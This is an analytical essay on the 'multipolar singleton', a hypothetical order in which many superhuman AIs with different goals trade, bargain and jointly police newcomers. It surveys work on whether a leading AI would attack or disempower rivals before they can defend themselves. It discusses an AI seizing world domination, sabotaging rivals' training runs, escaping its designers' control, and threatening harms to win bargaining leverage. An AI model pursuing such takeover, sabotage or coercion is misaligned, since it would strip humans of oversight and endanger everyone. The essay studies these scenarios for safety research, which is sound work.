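# The multipolar singleton: could many AIs with different goals form one stable, peaceful order?

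## What is a multipolar singleton?

A multipolar singleton is a hypothetical world order in which many superhuman AIs with different final goals settle their disputes peacefully, trade with one another, and jointly stop any newcomer or member from taking over. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger named the idea in *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*. A global solution is an arrangement that makes every AI on Earth safe. A laboratory that makes its own AI harmless has only a local solution, since somebody else can still build a dangerous one. Turchin and Denkenberger list four kinds of global solution: nobody builds advanced AI, the first powerful AI prevents all others, many AIs keep one another in check, or humans become part of the AI. The multipolar singleton is their version of the third kind.

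Few people have worked on the idea of a multipolar singleton. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) observes that most discussion of advanced AI has, at least until recently, assumed that a single AI will end up in charge. Everything written about the alternative is speculative, and much of it uses the same few terms in different senses, so those terms need to be defined carefully.

### The basic terms

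Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. This definition leaves open what the superintelligence is trying to do. A final goal is what an AI pursues for its own sake. An AI whose final goal is to prove theorems may also seek money and computers, but only as means to prove more theorems. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. If he is right, great intelligence does not guarantee goodwill towards humans, and two superintelligences need not have the same final goals.

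An aligned AI is one whose goals fit those of the humans concerned, so its goals depend on which humans those are. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that multiple AI systems may serve different private or public interests, and that their differing values would lead them to compete. So AIs could have conflicting goals even if each were perfectly loyal to its owner.

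The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call an outcome unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes the future, and multipolar if several shape it through their cooperation or hostility. In *Multipolar Scenarios*, a short entry on the forum LessWrong, Raemon and Dakara require only that no single AI or other agent takes over the world. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* places the two outcomes at opposite ends of a wide spectrum, with one centrally controlled AI policing the whole world at the unipolar extreme.

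Writers usually distinguish unipolar from multipolar outcomes by whether one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines the term more strictly, requiring that the leader can effectively counter every possible move by its opponents. In that paper's multipolar scenario, no AI gains such an advantage, perhaps because states have signed treaties against self-improving machines. A later shift in power could still produce a single ruler.

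The term "multipolar" covers both a world of AIs permanently at war and one in which they trade peacefully for a million years. The word "singleton" limits Turchin and Denkenberger's proposal to a small part of that range.

### Bostrom's singleton

In set theory, a singleton is a set with exactly one member. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, borrowed the word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy. It could also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

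The domain must include everyone within reach. On this definition, a world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations could reach it. Two singletons can exist in the same universe only if they are too far apart to affect each other.

Bostrom's singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart, or an uploaded human mind (a mind copied from a brain into a computer) that had become superintelligent and achieved world domination. In other examples, nobody rules. For instance, if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, Bostrom is willing to call those values, together with everyone who holds them, an agency.

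Bostrom's other example without a ruler is a self-enforcing moral code, the one most relevant to a society of AIs. Suppose followers of the code must favour one another. Once enough agents have adopted it and can monitor and enforce compliance well enough, outsiders do better by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. Bostrom requires the code to be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour across world society, which a universal custom of politeness would not do.

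Bostrom adds that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democratic state does. All singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as how to avoid an arms race that no participant wants. Bostrom allows that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral.

### The five conditions

Turchin and Denkenberger apply the word to a net of AIs in which, as they put it, global coordination results from constant negotiation and trade between entities with different values. They give five necessary conditions:

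- Many superhuman AIs exist.
- All of them find cooperation beneficial, and they have some mechanism for resolving conflicts peacefully.
- Their final goals are diverse, so that some of the goals are better for humans than others.
- Earth has boundless space around it, so that AIs can expand in different directions without getting in one another's way.
- The AIs find it worthwhile to run a shared defence, which the authors call AI police, against AIs that improve themselves without limit or are dangerous in some other way.

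The size of the universe is a fact, but the claims that every AI would gain from cooperating and would want to contribute to a common police force need supporting arguments. Turchin and Denkenberger do not suggest that listing these claims as conditions establishes them. Their main question is how to reach such an order at all, and whether it would then be stable, collapse into war or end as the dictatorship of one AI.

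*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) defines cooperation as the negotiation by which a society steers towards good equilibria (stable patterns of behaviour) and away from harmful ones. Competition between individuals can be part of cooperation if it helps the society find a good equilibrium. By this definition, the members of a multipolar singleton could compete fiercely for customers or territory and still be cooperating, as long as they had a peaceful way to choose and revise the rules.

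One purpose of having AIs with different final goals is to protect humans from a mistake in any one goal. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that if one AI rules the world and its makers got its final goal wrong, that mistake determines the whole outcome, whereas no single mistake does so among many AIs with many goals. They concede that some of these AIs may have goals that are bad for humans.

Diversity also makes the order multipolar. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on how advanced AI might come to concentrate power, assumes that agents with the same utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) would coordinate so well that we can treat them as a single agent. On that assumption, a thousand copies of one AI would count as one pole. Turchin and Denkenberger list copying the first AIs among the ways to increase the number and diversity of AIs, but copying alone would seem to increase only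 the number.

I find the condition about space the hardest to square with Bostrom's definition.

Room to expand into space may remove a motive for war among AIs, but it also makes their common order harder to hold together. A government limited to Earth is not a singleton if there are independent colonies elsewhere, and AIs that left Earth in different directions and ran their own affairs would be such colonies. To avoid this, they would have to stay under the common rules as they spread, or travel so far apart that they could no longer affect one another. They also could not race one another to colonize space. In a message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1998) ruled out the economist Robin Hanson's scenario in which competing colonists burn up the resources of the cosmos in their hurry, because a singleton would not permit such waste.

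*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) brought the idea to a journal, with the ethicist Brian Patrick Green added as third author. It keeps all five conditions and mostly softens their wording. Each direction in space now holds "a very large number of stars" instead of infinitely many, and the AIs' "infinite goals" are now very ambitious ones. More importantly, it qualifies the manuscript's claim that a diversity of values guarantees the survival of the good ones. The journal version adds that this works only as long as the values do not "destructively interfere", and that where they do, solutions must be found, though it does not offer any.

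### Why the name is not a contradiction

Many writers use "singleton" to mean one AI that runs everything, and in that sense "multipolar singleton" is a contradiction. *Paths to singleton*, for example, defines a singleton as a single superintelligent agent in control of everything, and contrasts it with a stable multipolar outcome.

In Bostrom's usage, many AIs with different goals can form a singleton. A singleton needs a single agency that decides at the highest level, but any number of minds can make up that agency. Bostrom wrote in a 1998 message that a singleton does not imply a unity of mind and could contain lots of independent minds. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, humanity would be a singleton if it behaved roughly like a coherent agent. A multipolar singleton is therefore a group whose members have different goals but act together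 on matters that concern the whole world.

A concept this roomy could let in almost any peaceful arrangement, however. Bostrom's two powers make a reasonable test of which arrangements qualify.

Two AIs that merely deter each other fail both conditions for a singleton, even if their peace lasts for a thousand years. Each could destroy the other, each knows it, and neither attacks. Nobody can prevent threats to this order, because each AI is itself the greatest threat and no joint body could restrain it. Nobody controls the domain either. The balance of forces determines the border, and no one could move it or tax either side. The two AIs might agree to crush any third that appeared, but this would give them power only over outside threats, not over the threat they pose to each other.

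Suppose that a group of AIs signs a treaty, watches for violations and punishes them together. The group can prevent threats to the order if its combined strength exceeds that of any outsider and of any member or faction that breaks away. It controls its domain if it can also settle who gets which territory and make members contribute to enforcement. A promise not to attack, with no means of settling anything else, would not make the group a singleton. Bostrom's definition requires these abilities, but a singleton may seldom use them. He counts as a singleton a superintelligent machine that guarantees security and is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life. The treaty's members could likewise leave one another alone most of the time, provided that they were able to act together when it mattered. Such a group deserves the name "multipolar singleton", and it closely resembles Bostrom's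 self-enforcing code, with AIs as the followers.

AIs that have merged into one easily pass the test. Hibbard's book suggests the process might begin with several AIs sharing their models of the world and negotiating a common utility function, much as humans cooperate in politics and trade. *Paths to singleton* describes a harsher bargain, in which the weaker of two AIs negotiates its surrender. If the weaker AI holds 30% of their combined resources, the stronger could rewrite its own goals to spend between 0% and 30% of the resources on what the weaker one wanted. The result is a merged agent, a single AI that pursues an agreed combination of the original AIs' goals. It has both of Bostrom's powers, but it is no longer multipolar. Turchin and Denkenberger seem to agree, since they classify AIs that merge as "One AI".

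The difference between a treaty and a fusion is therefore whether the members keep their own final goals. AIs that keep them may some day have a reason to break the treaty, so a multipolar singleton needs enforcement that a merged agent does not.

### From two AIs to too many to count

Turchin and Denkenberger regard the number of superintelligent AIs as the most important variable. That number depends on how many teams are building them and on the speed of takeoff, the climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The slower the takeoff, the more AIs there will be. The journal version adds any upper limit on how intelligent an individual AI can become. Turchin and Denkenberger then distinguish four sizes, which they admit are vague.

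The smallest scenario has two AIs in a "semi-stable" standoff like the Cold War. The overview associates it with a tight arms race and a defence based on mutual assured destruction, in which each side could still destroy the other after being attacked. This is the deterrence case, which fails Bostrom's test. The two AIs could form a multipolar singleton only by adding a joint authority over both of them, and it is hard to see who would enforce a ruling against either.

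The next possibility is a world of several to several dozen AIs, which the paper compares to today's nation-states. The AIs might grow out of states or large companies. This size suits the treaty case best, because a member that broke the rules would face a coalition of all the others, and there would still be few enough parties to negotiate directly.

A population of thousands to billions of AIs would have relations more like those between individual people. The authors expect such a population to come from uploaded minds, augmented humans or genetic modification. The journal version adds that no single AI in it would be significantly above human level, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's first condition, that many superhuman AIs exist. Because that condition concerns individual AIs, it would not be enough to reply that the population as a whole would be superhuman, even though the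 authors expect the combined intelligence of a net to protect it against any rogue.

At the far end, the number of AIs is almost infinite, as in an internet of things with an AI at every node. Turchin and Denkenberger liken this to what they call an AI medium, a process such as a market or biological evolution that produces results no participant planned. Elsewhere in the manuscript, though, they distinguish a medium from a net of AIs because a net involves more coordination of goals. They also report a worry that one agent inside a medium could improve itself faster than the rest and destroy the medium. A singleton must be able to prevent threats to itself, so even a very orderly market is not a singleton if it cannot stop such an agent.

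## Would there be several AIs of comparable power?

All four sizes that Turchin and Denkenberger describe are possible only if the first superhuman AI does not prevent a second from emerging, and it might. Other powerful agents could interfere with its goals, whatever they are, and are easiest to stop while they are still weak. The number of AIs that reach comparable power therefore depends on how long the first one's head start is and what it can do in that time.

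### Decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as a lead sufficient for complete world domination, depends on what the leader can do to everyone else. An AI could be far cleverer than its rivals and still lack one, for instance because they could destroy its data centres in retaliation. A state or a group of people could also hold one. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on how AI could shift power between nations, includes a story in which a nuclear-armed state secretly builds superintelligence first and then achieves hegemony. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by the humans who control a superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by the AI itself.

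The essay on geopolitics also finds it implausible that several groups would each hold such an advantage at different times, because the first would use it to entrench its influence over the future. That seems right for an AI that single-mindedly pursues one goal, but less obviously so for states. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own, though its early arsenal was small and may never have amounted to a decisive advantage.

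Bostrom gives an example, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote, of how a modest lead could become decisive. A project takes a year to bring its AI from human level to strong superintelligence. It spends nine months reaching the crossover, the point from which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and the rest takes three. If the runner-up starts six months later, the leader has strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before the runner-up reaches the crossover. But the result depends heavily on the size of the lead. On this timetable, the leader needs a start of more than three months to finish before the runner-up reaches the crossover. With a two-month lead, the runner-up would reach it in month 11, while the leader still had a month to go.

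### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask the narrower question of whether the first AI can disempower the second before the second has protected itself. They assume that both AIs are strategic and seek power. Each AI goes through a takeoff, which they define as the period from when it comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals autonomously and can attack or defend. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence in place. A completed defence stops any attack.

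Their Lag-Attack-Defense model has four quantities, all of them lengths of time: the takeoff time, the lag between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's, the time it takes to plan and carry out an attack, and the time it takes to plan and carry out a defence. Counting from the start of the first AI's takeoff, the first AI can strike after

takeoff time + attack time,

and the second is safe after

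lag + takeoff time + defence time.

Takeoff time appears in both sums and cancels, so the first AI wins exactly when

attack time < lag + defence time.

Because the defender starts late, it can survive only if its response takes less time than the attack, by a margin greater than the delay.

Because of this cancellation, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree with Bostrom, who thinks the shape of the takeoff matters, and with Turchin and Denkenberger, who expect a slower takeoff to produce more AIs. The cancellation assumes that both AIs' takeoffs last equally long and that timing alone decides who wins. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that the shape of the takeoff would matter if each side's capability also affected who won.

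Nobody knows the three remaining times, so the model needs probabilities. If each time follows a normal distribution, independently of the others, then so does lag plus defence time minus attack time, and the chance of a unipolar outcome is the chance that this quantity is above zero. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two cases, in which SD stands for standard deviation, a measure of how uncertain each estimate is:

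| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance of a unipolar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean 60, SD 3 | mean 6, SD 1 | mean 3, SD 1 | almost 1 |
| mean 15, SD 3 | mean 30, SD 3 | mean 3, SD 1 | about 0.003 |

Any unit of time works if it is used throughout. If the unit is a day, the leader in the first case has two months to carry out a six-day attack. In the second case, the leader needs a month to attack, and the follower puts up its defence well before then. The mean in this case is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12, and the standard deviation is √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4. The leader wins only if the result is at least about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of about 0.003.

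These answers are so confident because the spreads are narrow. If the standard deviations of the lag and the attack time were 6 instead of 3, the same calculation would give the leader a chance of about 8%. Forecasts of how superhuman AIs will behave should be much less certain than the narrow spreads imply.

A cruder method works for someone who can only guess which of the three times is longest. The first AI is sure to win if defence takes longer than attack, or if the lag is longer than the attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine a person who expects a lag of months and attacks and defences that take days. This person assigns a 92% probability to the orderings that guarantee victory, so the chance of a unipolar outcome is at least 92%. Under the remaining orderings, the outcome could be unipolar or multipolar.

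Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that both conditions are likely to hold. For attack and defence, they draw on computer security research. Suppose a program has a hundred flaws, and attacker and defender each have the resources to find one. The defender is safe only if both find the same flaw, a chance of one in a hundred if they search at random. As the defender spends more, it can find and repair nearly all of the flaws, and may gain the advantage. The lag depends on how many projects are under way, since more projects leave smaller gaps between them, and on whether progress comes in unpredictable jumps.

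Recent evidence from computer security is mixed on whether AI favours attackers or defenders. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders had already found the flaws and written the fixes, but the attacks were ready before the fixes reached users. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners had been using that model to find and fix flaws before the public could use it. A developer can give defenders this kind of head start whenever it controls who gets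 a model first.

Permanently disabling an AI would take far more than breaking into a browser. An AI with copies in many data centres could survive the loss of most of them, so the attack time would be much longer than the security literature suggests.

### Would the leader choose to attack?

So far the leader attacks automatically. In a second version of the model, it attacks only if it expects to do better that way. Let W be the leader's utility if it attacks and wins, F its utility if it attacks and fails, and N its utility if it leaves the follower alone. If p is the probability that it gives to winning, it attacks when pW + (1 − p)F is greater than N, which is the same as

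p > (N − F) / (W − F).

If, for illustration, the leader's utility is W = 100 for a successful attack, N = 20 for restraint and F = 0 for a failed attack, it attacks when it thinks its chance of winning is above 20%. If failure is no worse than restraint (F = N), it attacks on any chance of winning. A leader that is 92% sure of victory is very hard to deter, because with the same W and N, F would have to fall to −900.

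Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that a failed attack could hurt the attacker, because other AIs would refuse to trade with it or would retaliate. Holding back is also risky, since the follower may one day overtake the leader and attack. They conclude that leaders will almost always attack unless failure brings a substantial penalty, and that followers will almost always defend, because being caught without a defence means permanent disempowerment and even a small chance of finishing one in time is worth taking.

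In their view, letting each AI choose between attack and defence changes little. A follower's attack on a defending leader works only if the follower's lag plus its attack time is shorter than the leader's defence time, and the follower also risks being struck first. They think the leader would rarely choose to defend, since a failed attack would leave it about as well off as a successful defence. This is in tension with their hopes for deterrence, because if other AIs did punish failed attacks severely, defending would be much the better choice for a leader with any real doubt about winning.

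Doubt about who is ahead has a larger effect. Suppose an AI knows the gap is six months but thinks it is equally likely to be leading or trailing. Its attack may be almost certain to work if it leads, but if it trails, the attack will probably fail, and a rival may destroy it while it prepares. Its chance of victory falls to roughly a half, and a defence becomes far more valuable. In this model, secrecy about relative strength therefore makes attacks less likely. Political scientists often conclude that better information prevents wars, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that it does so by helping the parties bargain, which the AIs in their model do not do.

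Having more AIs can also favour defence, because an AI that wants sole control must divide its resources among attacks on every rival while protecting itself from each of them. But rivals behind the nearest follower add no protection if all rivals need the same time to defend themselves and the leader can attack them all at once without slowing down. An attack quick enough to defeat the nearest follower will then also defeat everyone further behind. Additional AIs help when they narrow the gap between the leader and its nearest follower, stretch the leader's resources, or include some that are unusually quick to defend themselves or hard to attack.

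Encouraging more projects has a drawback that the model doesn't include. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that this would make it harder for humans to agree not to build power-seeking AI at all, and harder to detect and disable such AIs. They are more comfortable recommending better automated repair of software flaws, which would protect humans as well as AIs.

*The Polarity Problem* is a working draft, which its two authors posted to ask for feedback. The Center for AI Safety's profile of one of them, *Simon Goldstein*, lists the paper without naming a journal, although it names one for another paper by the pair. The model also considers only the first encounter between two AIs. If neither disables the other immediately, the outcome counts as multipolar, whatever may happen ten years later.

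### Can self-improvement turn a small lead into a large one?

The model takes the attack time as given, but a leader that improved itself quickly might shorten its attack time while its rivals were still catching up. How much it gains depends on how long it needs to double its capability, compared with the length of its lead. "Double" is used loosely here, since capability has no agreed unit.

Suppose that leader and follower improve at the same exponential rate, four months apart. The ratio between their capabilities then stays constant, and its size depends on the doubling time. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is twice as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 16 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, more than 100,000 times. A leader with a small head start is therefore far more capable than its rivals only if its doubling time is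 much shorter than its lead.

The leading AI may not pull far ahead of its rivals. If an AI can improve only by training a successor, and the training takes three to six months, a leader four months ahead completes at most one round before the follower begins its own. Returns to effort also seem to diminish. Language models need ever larger additions of computing power to achieve equal reductions in error. Chips and power stations take months or years to build, however clever their designer is. If progress slows as capability rises, the follower gains on the leader.

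The leader would also have to turn its greater intelligence into power before the follower catches up. If its lead is only a matter of months, winning elections or cornering markets would probably take too long. Sabotaging a rival's training runs, by deleting the model or inserting small errors into its code, could be much faster, but whether it worked would again depend on the balance between attack and defence. The leader could also outgrow its rivals without disabling them, if they did not combine against it.

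The first argument for fast self-improvement is that the three-to-six-month cycle describes how AI companies train models now, and an AI may find other ways to improve. Without training a successor, it could rewrite the software around its neural network in hours, or learn new skills as it works. Nobody knows how far such improvements could go.

Returns might also increase. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) works out the mathematics of an intelligence explosion, in which each advance makes the next one come sooner. In its numerical illustration, capability starts out growing at a rate that would double it in 4.5 months if the rate stayed the same, but growth keeps speeding up and capability becomes infinite after 16.65 months. The paper does not offer this as a forecast, and no real quantity becomes infinite, but the growth before that point matters to a race. Under the simplest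 growth law that fits those two figures, a leader four months ahead is twice as capable as its follower when the follower starts. One month before the leader's capability would become infinite, the leader is about 60 times as capable as the follower, though still only four months ahead.

Much therefore depends on the length of the takeoff. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of a race between laboratories, reports the AI Futures Model's forecasts for a takeoff at full speed. The median forecasts lie between 9 and 18 months. Each forecast also leaves a 10% chance of a much slower takeoff, lasting at least 3.6 years in the fastest case and at least 15.5 years in the slowest. A four-month lead is nearly half of a nine-month takeoff but only about 2% of a fifteen-year one.

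If AI were already speeding up AI research a great deal, one might expect its measured capabilities to improve at an increasing rate. The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into a single score. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering). Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. Progress had sped up before this steady rise, and according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, that acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, or training by reward. A new training method is therefore enough to explain the acceleration.

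This is weak evidence against a runaway process so far. AI could be doing a growing share of the research while the remaining problems get harder, so that the two effects cancel out. Test scores on an index may also rise in a straight line while something that matters more, such as the length of the tasks an AI can complete, grows exponentially.

### How far apart are today's developers?

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

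Seven weeks probably understates the gap between companies, because when a company's new model displaces its own older one, the nearest rival may still be some way behind. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts only 12 times since GPT-4 that the record passed from one laboratory to another. Even so, most leads would be shorter than the three months that the leader needs on Bostrom's timetable.

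There are few leading companies, and a world of thousands or millions of AIs would need capable models in many more hands. The best guide here is how far open-weight models lag behind the best models in the world. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model because its developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained network. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available and the last date on which the world's best model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model's estimated score must exceed that of the model it is catching up with. The average difference in score was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year, so the six-month figure seems more accurate.

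The true gap may well be wider. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as wide on private tests as on public ones.

For an AI that might have to fend off a cyberattack, general scores matter less than skill in computer security. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed models in that field. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found the previous version, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, a United States government centre that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in this field than the strongest closed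 American models. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a lag of months gives the leader ample time to attack if an attack takes days.

### Why products are a poor guide to autonomous AIs

None of these figures measures the lag in the model, which is the time between the takeoffs of two AIs that pursue their own goals. A benchmark measures what an AI can do on tasks people give it. Two companies could sell equally good AIs even if only one of them let its AI run its research.

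Release dates can also mislead. Epoch warns that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, commerce or competition. A company whose unreleased model was speeding up its research would have a strong reason to keep it from competitors. Companies could then release closely matched products while their internal models differed widely in capability. But if every company holds its best model back for about as long, the gaps between unreleased models resemble those between released ones.

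Some followers may keep up only because they learn from the leader, by copying its published methods or training on its model's answers. They would fall behind if the leader stopped publishing and selling access to its model. A rival that stole the leader's model, however, would close the gap in a day. Even then, two owners of identical models would not have equal power if one had ten times as many computers to run copies on.

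The first AI to act autonomously might not be the most capable one. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, takeoff ends only once an AI is pursuing its goals autonomously, which may happen by its designers' choice, by accident or through the AI's own efforts. A careless company in third place could lose control of its AI while the leader still kept a more capable one confined. The first autonomous AI would then have much stronger rivals that had not yet begun to act.

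## Why would AIs with different goals trade rather than fight?

Suppose several AIs reach comparable power, and none can disable the rest. They want different things, and there is no government above them to settle their disputes. Scholars of international relations have often treated the lack of such a government as enough to explain war between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon objected that it explains why nothing stops a war, but not why anyone would choose one, since fighting destroys things the two sides could have kept and shared.

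### The bargaining range

Suppose two AIs, A and B, dispute resources worth 1 in total, and the winner of a war would take them all. A would win with probability p. Fighting would leave A worse off by a and B worse off by b, whoever won. A can then expect p − a from war, and B can expect 1 − p − b.

Now suppose they settle peacefully, with a share x for A and 1 − x for B. A does better than in a war if x is greater than p − a. B does better if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − b, which is the same as x being less than p + b. So both prefer any settlement in which

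p − a < x < p + b.

This set of settlements is the bargaining range. If A would win a war with probability 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 to the fighting itself, both do better than war under any settlement that gives A a share between 0.5 and 0.7. At x = 0.6, for instance, A gets 0.6 instead of an expected 0.5, and B gets 0.4 instead of 0.3. The range is as wide as the two losses from fighting added together, unless one end would fall below 0 or above 1.

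Fearon measures the losses from war relative to the value of the prize, which matters a great deal for superhuman AIs. Losing a thousand data centres would be a huge loss in a fight over one power station but negligible in a fight over a galaxy. A larger prize therefore narrows the bargaining range, unless the war could also destroy the prize.

The derivation needs three assumptions. The first is that there is some true probability that A would win. The AIs may disagree about what it is, and mutual optimism is one reason parties miss deals inside the range, but both should know that the range exists. The second is that neither AI likes gambling for its own sake. The third is that they can divide the prize finely enough to agree on a split inside the range.

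Matter, energy and computing time are easy to divide. Some prizes, such as a throne, are not, but Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, because one side can usually compensate the other with something else. For example, the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. Rivals can also draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to share out construction contracts among families. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) goes further and argues that a bargaining range exists even when the prize is indivisible.

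### What different goals add

So far the two AIs want the same thing, and peace only saves them what they would lose by fighting. If their goals differ, each may have something the other values more.

Suppose there are 100 units of matter near Earth and 100 units far away. A gets 3 units of utility from each near unit and 1 from each distant unit, and B gets the reverse.

| Arrangement | A's utility | B's utility |
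|---|---|---|
| Each takes half of both | 50 × 3 + 50 × 1 = 200 | 50 × 1 + 50 × 3 = 200 |
| A takes all the near matter, B all the distant matter | 100 × 3 = 300 | 100 × 3 = 300 |
| A takes everything | 100 × 3 + 100 × 1 = 400 | 0 |

If the two AIs specialise, each gets 300, which is 50% more than it would get from an equal half. War is a worse option for evenly matched AIs, even if the fighting used up and destroyed nothing. Winning everything is worth 400, so an AI with an even chance of winning can expect only 200. It would need a better than 75% chance of victory to prefer war to specialising.

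Even then, the two could adjust the terms. Suppose war would cause no losses and A would win with probability 0.9, so A expects 360 from fighting and B expects 40. If A instead takes all the near matter and 70 units of the distant matter, it gets 370, and the remaining 30 units are worth 90 to B, so both do better than they would expect to by fighting. If both AIs valued every unit of matter at 2, every division would add up to 400, and no deal could make both better off than such a war. Different goals can therefore create a bargaining range where the losses from war alone would not.

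The more the goals differ, the larger the gain. If each AI valued its favourite matter only 1.1 times as much as the other kind, specialising would improve on equal halves by about 5%. However large the ratio, specialising in this example can at most double what each AI gets.

Forethought's 2025 essay *Convergence and Compromise* lists differences that could still give groups reasons to trade in a technologically mature civilisation. Some groups may want rocky planets to live on, while others want to preserve beautiful regions of space. Some may care more about our solar system than about remote galaxies, or want resources sooner. They may also differ in their attitudes to risks that no technology can remove, such as the chance that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Disagreement about the future, a common reason for trade, would probably become rarer because investors would have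 superintelligent advice.

### How would they divide the gains?

The bargaining range contains the deals that both AIs prefer to war. Which of these deals they make depends partly on the disagreement point, which is what each AI gets if negotiation fails. That could be war, or the AIs could go on living apart, each with half of both kinds of matter and a utility of 200.

The Nash bargaining solution, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, is the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement points. If the AIs start from equal halves, that deal is full specialisation, which gives each a gain of 100, for a product of 10,000. If B also gave A one unit of distant matter, A's gain would rise to 101 but B's would fall to 97, for a product of 9,797.

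Nash showed that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. It never picks a deal if another would be better for both parties. It treats parties in identical positions identically. Removing options that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the result. Neither does changing the units in which we express either party's utility. The last condition is attractive for AIs with alien goals, since nobody knows how to compare one AI's satisfaction at making a paperclip with another's at proving a theorem.

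Other rules give other divisions. Return to the stronger A, which expects 360 from a free war while B expects 40. Under each of these rules A takes all the near matter, and they differ over the distant matter:

| Rule | Distant matter for A | Distant matter for B | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash: largest product of gains | 73.3 | 26.7 | 373.3 | 80 |
| Equal gains for both | 80 | 20 | 380 | 60 |
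| Largest total utility | 60 | 40 | 360 | 120 |

B gets twice as much distant matter under the last rule as under equal gains, so the AIs could agree that a deal is better than war and still have a lot to argue about. The equal-gains and largest-total rules also require a common unit of utility, and each AI would have a reason to propose a unit that favoured it.

An AI that wants little tends to do well. Suppose that 10 units of matter out of 100 would satisfy one AI completely, that the other wants as much as possible, and that both get nothing if they disagree. Nash's rule gives the modest AI all 10 units. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get, gives that AI about 9.1.

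Forethought points out that the timing of the bargain matters for the same reason. Today, someone with a few pressing needs and an open-ended wish for more could get most of what they want just by having those needs met. Once they are rich, only the wish for more is left, and a small concession won't satisfy it.

The terms of a deal depend on what each side gets if they fail to agree, so an AI can gain by making that outcome worse for its rival. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so she can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her resources. Bob would be better off if Alice did not exist, whether or not he gives in. An AI that refuses on moral grounds to make such threats could lose most of its resources to one that makes them. If Alice carries out even a few of her threats, the harm could outweigh what others gain from trade, especially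 on moral views that give more weight to suffering than to happiness.

### Moral trade

In the example of near and distant matter, each AI was merely indifferent to much of what the other wanted. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that people can also trade when they think each other's goals are wrong. He defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views.

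In one of his cases, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that defends gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that campaigns for gun control. The two gifts would roughly cancel out. Both also think well of Oxfam, so they agree to send it the whole $2,000. They still disagree about guns, but each thinks the world is better for the deal. In another case, Paul gives to the poor and thinks animals have no moral standing. He becomes a vegetarian in exchange for Victoria giving 1% of her income to fight poverty.

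Two AIs that each spend a tenth of their resources undoing the other's work could both stop, and each could then spend that tenth on its own final goal. Neither would need anything like a moral view to do this.

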